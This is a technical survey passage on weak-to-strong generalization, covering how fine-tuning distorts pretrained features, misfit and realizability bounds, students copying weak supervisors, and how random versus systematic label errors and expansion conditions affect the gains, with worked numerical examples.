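The best-known account of how fine-tuning can damage features predates weak-to-strong training. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared probes with full fine-tuning on ten image benchmarks, training both on true labels. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than probes on test images like those in the training set (85% against 83%), but less accurate on images from a different source (59% against 66%).

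Their theory uses a two-layer linear network, and a version with two inputs shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is *x₁* + *x₂*, and the network has learned exactly this feature, *h* = *x₁* + *x₂*, in pretraining. The last layer multiplies *h* by a number *v*, which starts at 0. In the training data, *x₂* is always 0.

A probe learns *v* = 1 and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning can also change the feature to *bx₁* + *cx₂*, where *b* and *c* start at 1. Training leaves *c* at 1 because *x₂* is always 0 in the training data, while *b* and *v* grow until their product is 1. With very small steps, *v*² − *b*² stays constant during training, so *b* ends at about 1.27 and *v* at about 0.79. The network learns *x₁* + 0.79*x₂*, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever *x₂* is not 0.

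If *v* had started at 1, training would have changed nothing. LP-FT applies this idea by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. Across the ten benchmarks, LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by about one point on familiar images and ten points on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues also found that LP-FT changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning could still beat probes on unfamiliar data when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

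With weak labels, distortion is not always harmful. Suppose the correct function in the two-input example has coefficients 1 and 1, and the supervisor gets the coefficient of *x₁* wrong.

| Supervisor's coefficient of x₁ | Coefficients learned by the probe | Coefficients learned by full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.79 |
| 1.5 (too high) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.04 |
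| 0.5 (too low) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.46 |

The probe has only one weight, so it carries the supervisor's error over to *x₂* in full. Full fine-tuning can fit part of the error by changing how the feature depends on *x₁*. The fine-tuned network is then much closer to the truth on *x₂* than the probe when the supervisor's coefficient is too high, but slightly further from it when the coefficient is too low. So the finding that probes do better on unfamiliar inputs may not apply to students with biased supervisors.

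Tomihari and Sato extended the analysis to transformers and found a second reason why LP-FT protects features. Training a probe makes the last layer's weights larger. In their equations, the change in features is proportional to the size of those weights, but the part of the output change that comes from moving features is proportional to the square of that size. A model with larger last-layer weights can therefore achieve the same change in output with less movement of the features. Their experiments on language datasets agreed with this account.

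### Attempts to limit the change

If distortion were the main obstacle in weak-to-strong training, limiting it should raise PGR. Burns and colleagues tried LP-FT, LoRA with various numbers of added weights, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). None improved significantly on ordinary fine-tuning.

This is only weak evidence that the movement of features is harmless. The experiments were preliminary, and the team did not tune each method carefully. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, whereas most of the benefit Kumar and colleagues found was on unfamiliar data. The team also notes that its strong students were bad at imitating the weak labels. Regularization could matter more for a student that fits them well.

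Later measurements confirm that the features of language models change during fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares the representations of held-out entities before and after fine-tuning. The average cosine distance, which measures change in direction, reached about 11% under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and about 5% under self-distillation, which also trains the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs. Their representations also moved relative to one another, which matters because a new probe could compensate for a uniform shift by changing only its constant.

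The type of training also matters. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger and faster changes in behaviours such as safety and factuality, and the internal directions associated with those behaviours also shifted. Weak-to-strong training is usually supervised, so the fixed-representation assumption is probably less accurate for it than for this kind of reinforcement learning.

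Neither of those papers is about weak labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used weak labels to train reward models, which score chat responses, and tested them on preference datasets that neither the supervisor nor the student had trained on. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = loss on weak labels + λ × average squared distance between the student's features and the copy's

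The penalty applies only to the features of the response, by default in the last transformer layer. For students trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, ANCHOR raised their lead over the supervisor on the Anthropic Helpful dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. But one student trained with ANCHOR still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

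This is the most direct evidence so far that limiting feature movement can help a weakly supervised student. The penalty helped on unfamiliar data, where Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests it should. However, Le and colleagues trained every model with LoRA. Full fine-tuning leaves more room for the features to move, so the penalty might matter more there, but they didn't test this.

### Learning a hard feature from an easy one

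A few theories let the features change during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that starts from random weights, with no pretraining. Each input has three patches in random order. Two contain easy or hard signals about the class, and the third contains noise.

The linear supervisor can learn the easy signals, but each hard signal appears with either a plus or a minus sign, so its contributions to a linear score cancel out. On inputs with only hard signals, the supervisor is right half the time. The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can use separate units for the two signs and could in principle classify every input correctly.

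The student can learn the hard signals from inputs that also contain easy ones. The supervisor usually labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the student can associate the hard signal with the right class. The proof requires enough of these mixed inputs. With enough data, the student reaches almost zero test error before it has fitted all the weak labels, though further training can undo this.

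This result shows that feature learning can produce a gain even without good initial features, but the student's advantage there comes entirely from its architecture. In language models, the supervisor and student usually share an architecture and differ in size and pretraining, so the mechanism may account for only part of the gain.

### Eliciting a pretrained feature

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives pretraining a larger role. In its model, the true reward for a response is a sum over several tasks, and each task depends on the input through one direction. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining identifies the *s*-dimensional subspace that contains the target direction, but not the direction itself. The subspace dimension *s* is much smaller than the input dimension *d*.

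Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input from the student's own distribution, which lies almost entirely in the target subspace.
2. Ask the supervisor for a score *r*, clip it to a small range and replace it with *r·eʳ*.
3. Adjust the directions of the student's first-layer neurons by gradient descent.

The transformation in the second step speeds up the search. Let *z* measure how well a neuron aligns with the target, from 0 to 1. Without the transformation, the pull towards the target is proportional to a power of *z* (the third power in the paper's simulation). In a subspace of 128 dimensions, a typical starting value of *z* is about 0.09, and its cube is about 0.0007. With the transformation, the pull is proportional to *z*. The proof shows that a constant fraction of the target neurons then align closely with the target after roughly *s*^{3/2} steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

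The model keeps its features for other tasks if those tasks have more neurons than the target task or contribute less to the reward. According to the paper, standard fine-tuning on true scores for inputs from the whole space can instead turn neurons for a related task towards the target direction, so that they lose their original feature.

A simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and two tasks agreed with the theory. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, suitably initialized target neurons had an alignment of about 0.95, and the other task's neurons stayed at about 1. Under standard fine-tuning, the other task's neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong target, and the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps.

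The theorem guarantees the student's alignment only down to an error level that includes the supervisor's own alignment error, so it does not establish that the student has lower error than the supervisor on the target task. The student's proven advantage is that it learns the target while keeping knowledge of other tasks that the supervisor never had. The theorem also requires the error level to be small, at most on the order of 1/√*s*, so the theory describes how a nearly correct supervisor can bring out a feature and hardly applies to a badly biased one.

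The paper's weak-to-strong training procedure is also unusual. Burns and colleagues trained on fixed datasets and did not transform the labels, so in both respects their method is closer to the paper's standard fine-tuning than to its weak-to-strong training. The paper's analysis covers only the first layer and requires the target function to be even, meaning that it gives the same value for *t* and −*t*. All the experiments use synthetic data.

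### Pretraining as a warm start

Yao and colleagues use a simpler student, with a single direction *w* of length 1. The true answer is *f(v\* · x)* for a fixed nonlinear function *f*, and the supervisor uses the same *f* with a wrong direction in place of *v\**. The inputs vary most along one direction, which pretraining finds from unlabelled data by principal component analysis. Pretraining helps to the extent that this direction is close to *v\**.

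They choose an *f* with no overall linear or quadratic trend, so a student that starts in a random direction gets almost no signal about which way to turn. In high dimensions, it fails even with true labels. Near the truth, the gradient of the loss on weak labels satisfies

∇L_weak(w) · (w − v\*) ≥ μD² − φD

where *D* is the distance from *w* to *v\**. The first term is the pull towards the truth, whose strength depends on the curvature *μ*. The second is the most that the supervisor's bias can push the other way, where *φ* limits how much weak labels change the gradient. The pull is sure to win when *D* is greater than *φ/μ*.

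To turn this into a guarantee, Yao and colleagues assume that pretraining puts the student in the region where the inequality holds, that *φ* is small enough, and that the learning rate is low. Under these assumptions, the student stays in the region with high probability. Its expected squared distance from the truth is at most a weighted average of a starting value and a floor. The weight on the floor grows as training continues. For a very low learning rate, the floor is about 2(*φ/μ*)².

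The theorem guarantees an improvement over the supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the region and the student starts inside it. In that case, pretraining has already put the student closer to the truth than its supervisor. The loss on weak labels is zero when the student copies the supervisor, so its gradient is zero there too. If the supervisor is inside the region, the inequality then implies that the supervisor is within *φ/μ* of the truth. Its squared distance from the truth is therefore at most half of the floor, so the bound cannot show that the student gets closer.

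Their simulations are more encouraging. Students that started with a correlation of 0.7 or 0.9 with the truth soon did much better than the supervisor, but they also started closer to the truth than the supervisor, whose correlation was 0.5. In another simulation, a student that began with a larger error than its supervisor still overtook it with a suitable learning rate. Training can therefore produce a gain that the theorem doesn't cover. The model is far simpler than a transformer, since it has only one feature to learn and its pretraining is a single statistical calculation.

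### The Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

In their language-model experiment, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, and the one-billion-parameter models of each family as supervisors. The task was to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. For each dataset, they used 4,000 examples to train on true labels, 4,000 for weak supervision and 4,000 for testing. Each student trained for one pass, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

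Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia. Accuracy rose with further pretraining and eventually levelled off, with fluctuations. The pattern was similar for both model families and both datasets.

It is unclear how much we can learn about moving features from this experiment, because the paper describes the training in two ways. According to the main text, the accuracies come from a linear head on a frozen backbone, which would make the students linear probes. The appendix describes fine-tuning the models with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is more typical of fine-tuning a whole network. If the backbone stayed frozen, the experiment shows that pretraining improves the features available to a probe, but it does not test the theory's account of how a feature moves during weak training.

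The same ambiguity affects another result. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the students' accuracy rose and fell with that of linear probes trained on true labels, which accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation, depending on the model and dataset. This would suggest that training mostly builds on what is already linearly readable if the students were fully fine-tuned, but it would be unsurprising if their backbones were frozen, since both accuracies would then come from linear heads on features of the same pretrained model.

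## Realizability, and students that can also fit the weak labels

If no weighted sum of the features beneath a linear head equals the true target, realizability fails and the exact misfit theorem no longer applies. Charikar and colleagues therefore prove a second version that allows for a gap between the target and the best function available to the student, and that also covers training on a finite sample.

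### What a missed target costs

As before, *g* is the target, *w* the supervisor, *s* the student and *d* the average squared difference. Let *b* be the function in the student's set that is closest to the target, and let *ε* = d(b, g). This is the error that would remain even after perfect training on true labels. Let *n* be the number of weak labels and *C* a measure of how complex the student's set of functions is. If the set is convex and all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

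d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^{1/4}) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^{1/4})

The notation O(·) hides a constant factor in each term.

Because of the square root, even a small *ε* is expensive. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.25, the misfit is 0.10 and *ε* is 0.01, with unlimited data. The exact theorem would limit the student's error to 0.15. Before the proof simplifies them to O(√ε), the extra terms are

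2ε + 2√(ε · d(w, g)) + 2√(ε · d(s, b))

The first two terms are 0.02 and 0.10. The third depends on the distance between the student and *b*, which the proof bounds by (√0.25 + √0.01)² − 0.10 = 0.26, so this term is at most 0.102. Together the three add about 0.22, raising the bound on the student's error to about 0.37. The published bound then doesn't guarantee a gain, even though *ε* is only 4% of the supervisor's error. With this supervisor and misfit, it guarantees a gain only if *ε* is below 0.0025, or 1% of the supervisor's error.

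Much of the loss comes from the proof, which uses the triangle inequality twice to deal with *ε*. A more direct calculation keeps the Pythagorean expansion and applies the convexity step to *b* instead of *g*. The only new term is then twice the average of (*g* − *b*)(*s* − *w*), which cannot be lower than −2√(ε · d(s, w)). This gives

d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w) + 2√(ε · d(s, w))

In the example, the limit is now about 0.21, so the student must gain at least a little. In general, this version guarantees a gain whenever the misfit is more than four times *ε*. A frozen language model may still not meet this condition. On true labels, the probes of Burns and colleagues were ten points less accurate than fully fine-tuned models, which suggests that even the best available probe often approximates the target poorly.

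### The sample-size term

If *C/n* is 0.0001 and the hidden constant is 1, the term (C/n)^{1/4} is 0.1, which cancels the whole misfit in the example even if *ε* is zero. For a linear probe, *C* is roughly the number of features, so a probe with 1,000 features would need about ten million weak labels to reduce the term to 0.1.

For a student with four billion trainable weights and 4,000 weak labels, *C/n* is about a million if *C* grows in proportion to the number of weights. The term is then about 32, more than a hundred times the supervisor's error.

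Replacing the number of weights with a better measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random plus and minus signs attached to the *n* training inputs. A network that can match any pattern of signs on a few thousand inputs, as large networks generally can, has nearly the highest possible complexity. The bound has to cover every function in the set, including those that training would never reach from the pretrained weights, so it puts no useful limit on such a student's error. The extra terms can matter for small sets of functions too. On two chemistry datasets, Charikar and colleagues sometimes found that the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative, although a real error can't be negative.

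### Reaching the target and the supervisor together

The obvious remedy for a large *ε* is to give the student more functions to choose from. For a linear probe with unrestricted weights and unlimited data, we can calculate exactly what this does. Because such a student is a projection, its error has two parts:

student's error = ε + average of P(e)²

As before, *e* is the supervisor's error and *P(e)* is the part of it that the student's features can express. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) calls *P(e)* the transmitted part and proves that, for a student of this kind, only this part of the supervisor's error affects the result. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce different results in the same student, and which supervisor is better can depend on the student.

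Adding features can only lower the first part and raise the second. The table gives invented figures for a supervisor with an error of 0.25, assuming no correlation between the part of the target and the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express.

| What the student's features can express | ε | Transmitted error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target, little of the supervisor's error | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
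| Nearly all of the target, some of the supervisor's error | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| All of both | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The second student gains the most, but the first has the largest misfit, because part of its disagreement with the supervisor comes from its failure to match the target. Someone with only weak labels can measure the misfit but not the gain, so they could easily pick the wrong student.

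Full fine-tuning moves a large model towards the last row. It makes the target easier to represent, but a larger network of the same general design can usually reproduce a smaller one too, for instance by leaving its extra capacity unused. The student can then represent the weak supervisor's own function. No function can fit the weak labels better than the one that produced them, so a student that minimizes the loss exactly over all inputs must copy the supervisor. Its misfit, guaranteed gain and actual gain are then all zero. This holds whether or not the set of functions the student can represent is convex, because the closest function to the supervisor is the supervisor itself.

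The theorem can therefore hold for a fully fine-tuned student without explaining any of its improvement. Xu and colleagues raise a related objection that misfit theories often assume realizability but don't explain why a gain usually requires a larger student. In the linear case, once the set of functions the student can represent includes the target, enlarging that set can only make the student worse.

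### Copying in language models

Burns and colleagues expected copying in the limit of infinite data but did not have enough data to observe it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues came much closer in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to predict text. The only labels were the probabilities that a supervisor model, sometimes smaller than the student, assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word). They then measured how well the student predicted real text.

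Larger students could beat their supervisors only when training data was limited. In runs of 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the student's error on real text eventually rose again until it matched the supervisor's. Busbridge and colleagues give the same explanation as above, that the larger student can represent the supervisor's function and training on enough examples forces it to do so.

They also found that a student's predictions were closer to those of weaker supervisors than to those of more capable ones. This is a reason to doubt that large models are unable to imitate weak ones.

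The experiment differs from ordinary weak-to-strong training in two ways. Each label gave a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which carries far more information about the supervisor than a yes or no. The students also learned from the supervisor's predictions without first being pretrained on real text, so pretraining can't have kept them from copying the supervisor when data was limited. As Busbridge and colleagues point out, their explanation covers the end state but not why the student does better before reaching it.

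### Fitting the labels without copying the supervisor

With limited data, a student can fit every weak label it sees and still differ from its supervisor on new inputs. In the linear model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, if the student has more adjustable weights than there are weak labels, many settings of the weights fit all the labels perfectly. The training rule picks the setting with the smallest weights, which, with *m* labels, lies in an *m*-dimensional subspace of the space of weights. The supervisor's setting generally lies outside that subspace, so the student reaches zero training loss without copying the supervisor.

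They also study a student with more features than its supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features, filters out the supervisor's error. If labels are scarcer, adding more eventually destroys the gain, as in their simpler model. If features are scarcer, extra labels only reduce noise. A fully fine-tuned language model usually has far more weights than labels, so the first case seems the closer analogy. It also agrees with what Busbridge and colleagues observed.

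In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) explain which errors carry over to new inputs. They divide a frozen representation into a principal part, whose patterns in the sample reflect the whole population, and a small remainder that differs from one example to the next. The student can use the remainder to memorise individual wrong labels, but this hardly affects its answers on new inputs, because their remainders have little in common with those of the training inputs.

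This is a case of benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels but still predicts well. The student repeats a mistake on new inputs only if its principal part can express the mistake. According to Xue and colleagues, the student is most likely to inherit errors where its own principal features are adequate but the supervisor's are not. The theory takes the features as fixed, so full fine-tuning, which changes them, could remove this protection against repeating mistakes.

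The starting point also affects which solution training finds. When many settings of a linear model fit the labels, gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it began. In the near-linear regime, a fine-tuned student would therefore keep its pretrained answers wherever the weak labels don't force a change. If those answers are mostly right, this helps the student. But Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget a hard feature it learned in pretraining.

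Another protection is to stop training before the student has fitted the weak labels. Burns and colleagues made only a few passes over the data. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), extra passes brought the accuracy of larger Pythia models closer to that of their 70-million-parameter supervisor.

### Larger students and the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that larger students consistently repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students do, the opposite of what we would expect if capacity mattered most. They measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. Under plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students did repeat some mistakes. This trend with student size was strongest on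 inputs that the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when they measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy.

For example, suppose a supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. One student agrees with 57 of the supervisor's correct answers and repeats 24 of its 40 mistakes. This student agrees with the supervisor on 81% of the questions and answers 73% correctly, because it also gets right the 16 questions where it doesn't repeat the supervisor's mistake. A larger student that agrees with the same 57 correct answers but repeats only 18 mistakes agrees with the supervisor on 75% of the questions and answers 79% correctly.

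Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite earlier distillation research in which models failed to match another model's predictions despite having enough capacity.

The agreement figures alone are not enough to confirm this. On a yes/no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is right, so the larger students may just have known more of the answers. Agreement was also measured on test inputs, so a student could have fitted the wrong training labels without making the same mistakes on new inputs, as in Xue and colleagues' theory.

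Later results only partly support the finding. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), agreement with the supervisor also fell as students grew, but only from 0.90 to 0.87 under plain fine-tuning. These figures combine agreement on the supervisor's right and wrong answers.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong models significantly overfit wrong weak labels in mathematics. Greater ability evidently doesn't prevent a student from learning its supervisor's errors, at least on tasks like these. Filtering out the wrong labels was not enough, because it could leave a poorer set of questions and make the student worse at hard ones. When they improved both the labels and the questions, PGR rose significantly on two benchmarks and reached 1 for some models.

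*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed later evidence. It paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the OpenAI team's language tasks. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same strong model got right when trained on true labels, the students were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake about 28% of the time. The students were trained with a version of the auxiliary confidence loss, which encourages them to disagree with the supervisor, so plain fine-tuning might well have led to more copying.

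The students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the model trained on true labels got wrong. They apparently learned something from the supervisor that training on true labels did not bring out. The strong ceiling is therefore not a strict upper limit, and a student that ignored its supervisor too readily would lose this benefit.

Goel and colleagues also found that students reverted to their initial tendencies more often on unseen inputs than on training inputs. We would expect this if the students fitted many of the weak labels without learning the supervisor's whole function.

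Falling back on its own answer helps the student only if that answer is better than the supervisor's. If the student shares the supervisor's mistake, it will repeat the mistake whether or not it imitates the labels. The gain was smaller on tasks where the supervisor and student already made similar mistakes before weak training. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Goel and colleagues found that among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

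## Independent errors and systematic errors

When supervisors are equally accurate, the kind of mistakes they make can determine whether the same student reaches a PGR near 1 or shows no gain.

### Two sets of labels with 70% accuracy

Suppose a supervisor labels yes/no questions with 70% accuracy and the strong ceiling is 90%.

First, let the errors be random, so that each label has a 30% chance of being wrong whatever the question. Among 11 questions similar enough to share an answer, the majority of labels will be wrong about 8% of the time. Among 101 such questions, this happens less than once in 10,000 times. More generally, if the true answer to some kind of question is "yes" with probability *p*, the weak label is "yes" with probability

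0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the best answer to each question is the same as with true labels. Enough data can therefore bring the student close to 90% and its PGR close to 1. But the noise shrinks the difference between "yes" and "no" questions to 40% of its original size, so the student needs roughly six times as many examples.

Now suppose the labels are wrong on exactly the longest 30% of prompts. Similar long questions all have wrong labels, so the student can't find a correct majority among them. A student that learns the rule well enough to reproduce every label scores 70% and has a PGR of 0, and more data only makes the rule easier to learn. A student with a ceiling of 90% might do even worse. If it gives its best answer on short prompts and the opposite on long ones, it gets 90% of the short prompts and 10% of the long ones right,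 or 66% overall.

| Wrong labels | What the student learns | Agreement with weak labels | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | The task | 66% | 90% | 1 |
| Longest 30% | The task | 66% | 90% | 1 |
| Longest 30% | The task, with answers reversed on long prompts | 90% | 66% | −0.2 |
| Longest 30% | The exact labels | 100% | 70% | 0 |

A student that has learned the task disagrees with 34% of the labels, whether the errors are random or fall on long prompts. When the errors are random, the student can't match the labels any more closely than this on new questions, but when they fall on long prompts, it can match them much more closely by learning the length rule, which ordinary training rewards.

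Errors can average out without being strictly random, as long as the student cannot learn their pattern. For example, a supervisor's mistakes might depend on a complicated code computed from the letters of the prompt. The same question would always get the same wrong label, but the errors would look like noise to a student that cannot work out the code. Real supervisors' errors may well follow learnable patterns, such as the spurious correlations with demographic factors that *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers.

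### Supervisors built from the student's own features

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes with linear probes on the representation that a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each supervisor was a probe on only the first *k* features, and the student was a probe on more of them. The student could therefore copy its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with true labels and then gave hard labels to another 13,000.

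The students improved very little on these supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors on far more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because of the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

The team then flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

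A third experiment combined the two kinds of error. The team randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features, then trained a student with all the features on the resulting labels. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's before the flips, because it had removed the noise but kept the systematic errors. For example, if a supervisor is 75% accurate and random flips reduce the accuracy of its labels to 65%, a student that gets back to 75% is ten points more accurate than its labels without having corrected any of the supervisor's own mistakes.

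Something similar can happen without artificial flips, because a supervisor's errors depend partly on which examples it happened to train on. The theory of Xu and colleagues covers this case. With squared error, the average error across supervisors is the error of the average supervisor plus the variation between supervisors. A student that matches the average supervisor avoids the error due to variation but still makes the mistakes that every supervisor of that kind would make. If the total is 0.25 and variation accounts for 0.10, the student's error is 0.15.

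This may explain why standard remedies for noisy labels did not help in the OpenAI experiments. Burns and colleagues tried a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels and found no improvement over cross-entropy. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students imitate their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end.

Another approach is to find and remove the wrong labels. The OpenAI team kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) also treats weak-to-strong training as a problem of selecting the correct labels, and it warns that confidently wrong labels can be especially damaging when the data change. In that case, the supervisor's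 confidence is a poor guide to which labels to keep.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

The next experiments used fine-tuned language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues started from the true labels and flipped as many as the real weak supervisor had got wrong. They placed the errors in five different ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident
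- on the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between equally accurate sets of labels. Students quickly learned to reproduce the errors on long prompts but mostly did not learn the random ones, so the training curves also differed. These results suggest that students generalize better when the errors are harder to imitate.

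The two sets based on confidence differ in how much their wrong labels conflict with the strong model's knowledge. Errors on the questions where it is most confident contradict its most reliable answers. Errors on the questions where it is least confident often fall where it would have been wrong anyway, so on a yes/no question the wrong label matches its answer. Suppose the ceiling model gets 10 of 100 yes/no questions wrong, and all 10 are among the 30 with flipped labels. Its answers then agree with 80% of the labels, compared with 66% on average when the flips are random. A student could fit these labels fairly well by giving the answers it would have learned from true labels.

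Burns and colleagues point out that it is easy to choose errors that lead to good generalization, such as random noise, but that these have little in common with the errors people would make.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

The gains in the main experiments may occur because strong models are bad at imitating weak ones. To test this, Burns and colleagues included the weak supervisor's answer in every prompt and then asked for the student's, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every weak label without knowing anything about the task.

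Average PGR under ordinary fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. The auxiliary confidence loss did only slightly better on average.

This is strong evidence that the difficulty of copying contributes to the ordinary gain. The labels were as accurate as before and the question was still in the prompt, so the student could have done better, but it had an easier way to fit the labels.

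The test is extreme, since real inputs don't contain the supervisor's answer. But a model supervised by people might be in a similar position if it could predict their judgments accurately, because it could work out the likely label from the question.

### Expansion and robustness

Lang and colleagues replace independence with two conditions, one on the data and one on the student, that can hold even when every error is a fixed function of the input.

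Among all labelled inputs with the same true answer, such as negative film reviews, the share with wrong labels, *α*, must be below one half. Each input has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to that input and all its neighbours.

The condition on the data, called expansion, applies to every large enough set of correctly labelled inputs that some available student answers correctly and robustly. If such a set makes up a share *p* of all correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must make up a share greater than *c·p* of all wrongly labelled inputs. The constant *c* measures how well the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs connect.

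When both conditions hold, a student that copies the wrong labels also gets many correctly labelled reviews wrong, so it fits the labels worse overall.

Let *D* be the share of weak labels that the student disagrees with and *R* the share of inputs at which it isn't robust. If both are small enough, the theorem gives

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + R · 2α/(1 − 2α)

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, *c* is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 30% of the labels. If the student is robust everywhere, its error is at most 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, so it must beat its supervisor. If it is not robust at 5% of inputs, the limit rises by 0.075 to about 0.32, and the student is no longer guaranteed to beat its supervisor.

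The theory fits the earlier example well. When errors are random, most neighbours of a wrongly labelled question have correct labels, so expansion is strong. When the errors are on the longest prompts, most paraphrases of a wrongly labelled prompt are also long and wrongly labelled, so *c* is close to 0 and the theorem does not guarantee a gain.

We could restore expansion by also counting a short summary of a long prompt as its neighbour, but a student that had learned the length rule would then give neighbours different answers and fail the robustness condition. The same happens in the label-in-prompt test if two copies of a question with opposite opinions count as neighbours. The theorem allows any definition of a neighbour, but a broader one generally makes expansion easier to satisfy and robustness harder.

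We can't expect a language model to be perfectly robust, so Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. If a random input and a random neighbour get different answers 1% of the time, then at most 10% of inputs can disagree with more than a tenth of their neighbours. This version also requires that expansion still hold when a small share of the links between neighbours is ignored.

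*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests where expansion might come from. It builds on the same theorems and traces the effect to "overlap" inputs, which contain both a pattern the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can learn. Inputs with both easy and hard signals play much the same role in the theory of Oh and colleagues.

### A check on film reviews

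Lang and colleagues measured expansion on IMDb film reviews, with the rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" as the supervisor. The rule labels only about 6% of the reviews, and the figures below cover only those. The student was a linear classifier on frozen features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents sentences as vectors.

To find correctly labelled neighbours for wrongly labelled reviews, they used a paraphrasing model to rewrite each review without either word, then used GPT-4 to add the word that matched the true class. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". To look for the worst case, they trained five classifiers on different random subsets of the data and took the lowest expansion.

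| True class | Expansion (c) | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with rule | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student's figures are the worst of the five runs. The theory correctly predicted a gain on negative reviews and no guaranteed gain on positive ones. On average, the student was about two points more accurate than the rule on positive reviews, but the standard deviation between runs was almost five points.

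The student's representation matters a great deal. A second student, which used only word counts, had the same accuracy in each class as the rule. It could fit the labels by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring every other word. On the full test set, including reviews that the rule did not label, it scored 50%, compared with 82% for the student with SentenceBERT features.

However, the predicted limits leave out the robustness term. For positive reviews, the factor multiplying *R* is almost 2, so a student that is not robust at 10% of them has a limit of about 0.56 instead of 0.37. The experiment therefore supports the expansion condition in one setting but doesn't test whether the student meets the robustness condition.

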